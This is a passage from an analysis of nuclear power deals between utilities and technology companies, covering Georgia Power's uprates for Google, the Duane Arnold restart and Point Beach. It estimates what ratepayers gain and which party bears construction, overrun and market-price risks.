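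It is unclear what the $900 million in benefits includes. Swartz reports that Georgia Power says the money from Google will equate to that amount. But Google's Corio also mentions new capacity and "system-wide energy savings", which customers might have received from the uprates without Google.

In a hypothetical example, 96 megawatts of uprates would cost about $460 million at Constellation's estimate of $4,800 per kilowatt. Customers would pay about $846 million for them over 20 years on the terms in the first table. The example assumes that the added output saves $30 million a year on fuel and other power, and that Google pays another $30 million a year.

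| What counts as a benefit | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Google's payments | $600 million |
| Google's payments and the savings on power | $1.2 billion |
| Both, minus what customers pay for the uprates | $354 million |

Georgia Power could describe any of these as a projected benefit, but customers gain only if the last one is positive. In a letter to the commission, the company said it expects Google's revenue to put "downward pressure" on rates. Swartz explains that this usually means rates will be lower than they would have been without the revenue, though they could still go up.

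Even if the $900 million figure is accurate, the benefit per customer is small. Spread evenly over 20 years and Georgia Power's 2.8 million customers, it comes to about $16 a year each. Most households would get less than that if the commission divided the money according to electricity use, because businesses use more.

A cost overrun could reduce the gain. In the example, a 25% overrun would add about $15 million to what customers owe in the first year, or a little over $5 each. Google would cover that only if its fee rises with the cost of the work. Georgia Power says the arrangement helps protect other customers from the added costs, which is a weaker promise than Corio's statement that other customers in PJM will bear "none" of them.

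The commission should ask Georgia Power to publish at least the three totals in the table and to explain how an overrun would affect Google's fee. The company could do both without revealing much about the price.

### Georgia's rules for large loads

In December 2025 the commission approved about 9,900 megawatts of new supply that Georgia Power is building for data centers, roughly 100 times as much as the uprates. Construction could cost $16.5 billion, and customers could pay $50 billion to $60 billion over several decades, according to Mondaq's *Georgia Public Service Commission approves Georgia Power’s major generation expansion*.

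The approval, known as certification, lets the company start building and makes it possible to charge customers later, according to AJC's *Georgia Power, PSC staff strike deal to allow historic data center expansion* (2025). If the data centers don't come, the plants will still have to be paid for. The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Adopting Stipulation*, which settled the company's 2025 resource plan, accepted the company's demand forecast but noted that most of the growth came from one class of customers with "a lack of historic information". In *Testimony of Robert R. Stephens*, a witness for the commission's staff objected that the plan did not estimate how the new supply would affect customers' rates.

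Staff analysts later testified that, by their own estimate, the expansion could raise household bills by $20 a month, according to AJC's *Analysts warn Georgia Power bills will rise* (2025). In the settlement that followed, Georgia Power agreed to file its 2028 rate case so that other customers get at least $556 million a year in benefits from large users' revenue. Georgia Power's *Georgia PSC approves plan to deliver savings for electric customers* (2025) puts this at about $102 a year for a typical household, or $8.50 a month. If the new plants added $20 a month before that credit, the household would still pay $11.50 more a month.

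Georgia protects other ratepayers mostly through individual contracts. The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order on Georgia Power Company’s Revision to Rules and Regulations*, which responded to a December 2024 request from the company, lets Georgia Power set special terms for new customers above 100 megawatts, such as longer contracts and minimum bills. The company must send these contracts to the commission for review. This approach is more flexible than Virginia's published rates for data centers, but the public has a harder time checking whether each customer is paying enough.

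The largest test so far is OpenAI's planned data center near Savannah, which would use 3,200 megawatts. OpenAI agreed to pay for all the infrastructure needed to serve the center and to let Georgia Power cut the center's supply by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand peaks, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County*. Georgia Power now projects that large users will save a typical household $180 a year from 2029. Kann and Swartz (2026) report in *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* that commission staff approved the contract in August 2026 with extra protections for ratepayers, though critics wanted more.

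Consumer advocates have found at least one cost that such a contract may miss. According to SELC's *Resources for engaging at the Georgia Public Service Commission*, new large customers who pay for fuel through Georgia Power's real-time pricing rate do not contribute to some large categories of fuel costs. A data center could therefore pay for every wire and substation it needs and still leave other customers with part of the fuel bill. Making these customers contribute to those fuel costs would probably be worth more to households than Google's nuclear subscription, because the new data centers are much larger than the uprates.

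### Duane Arnold and Point Beach

NextEra Energy, a power company, plans to restart the Duane Arnold reactor in Iowa, which closed in 2020. Google has agreed to buy its power for 25 years. When NextEra announced the contract in October 2025, it also agreed to buy out the two cooperatives that owned 30% of the plant. One of them, Central Iowa Power Cooperative, agreed to take the output that Google doesn't buy, on the same terms as Google. NextEra's shareholders should bear any cost overrun on the restart, because the plant belongs to the company's competitive business and not to a regulated utility. But the detailed terms are private, and if the price can rise with the cost of the restart, the cooperative's rural customers will pay more, as will Google.

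NextEra also owns Point Beach in Wisconsin. We Energies, a regulated utility, has bought the plant's output since it sold the reactors to NextEra in 2007. Oracle wants to subscribe to part of that output through the utility, which would presumably leave the rest for We Energies' other customers. Oracle says it would absorb about $300 million in rising energy costs, to the benefit of more than one million customers, World Nuclear News reported. That is at most about $300 each, over an unstated number of years. Because the plant is already running, the deal carries no risk of construction overruns, but it also adds no supply. If We Energies has to replace the power Oracle takes, the cost could offset some of the $300 million.

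### Who bears each risk

Some of the entries below are inferences from who owns the plant, because the companies have kept many of the terms private.

| | Georgia Power uprates | Duane Arnold restart | Point Beach subscription | Constellation uprates in PJM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | Georgia Power's customers, minus Google's fee and any tax credits | NextEra, which recovers it from Google and the cooperative | None | Constellation, which recovers it from Google or Amazon and through tax credits |
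| Overruns | Customers, if the commission allows the cost and Google's fee doesn't cover it | Probably NextEra | No construction; NextEra pays for unexpected repairs unless its contract lets it raise the price | Probably Constellation |
| Market prices fall below the cost of the power | Georgia Power's customers | Google and the cooperative | Oracle for its share, We Energies' customers for the rest | Google or Amazon |
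| The technology company no longer needs the power | Google owes its fee for as long as the contract requires; other customers keep paying for the uprates and use the power | Google until its contract ends, then NextEra | Oracle until its subscription ends, then probably We Energies' customers | Google or Amazon until the contract ends, then Constellation |
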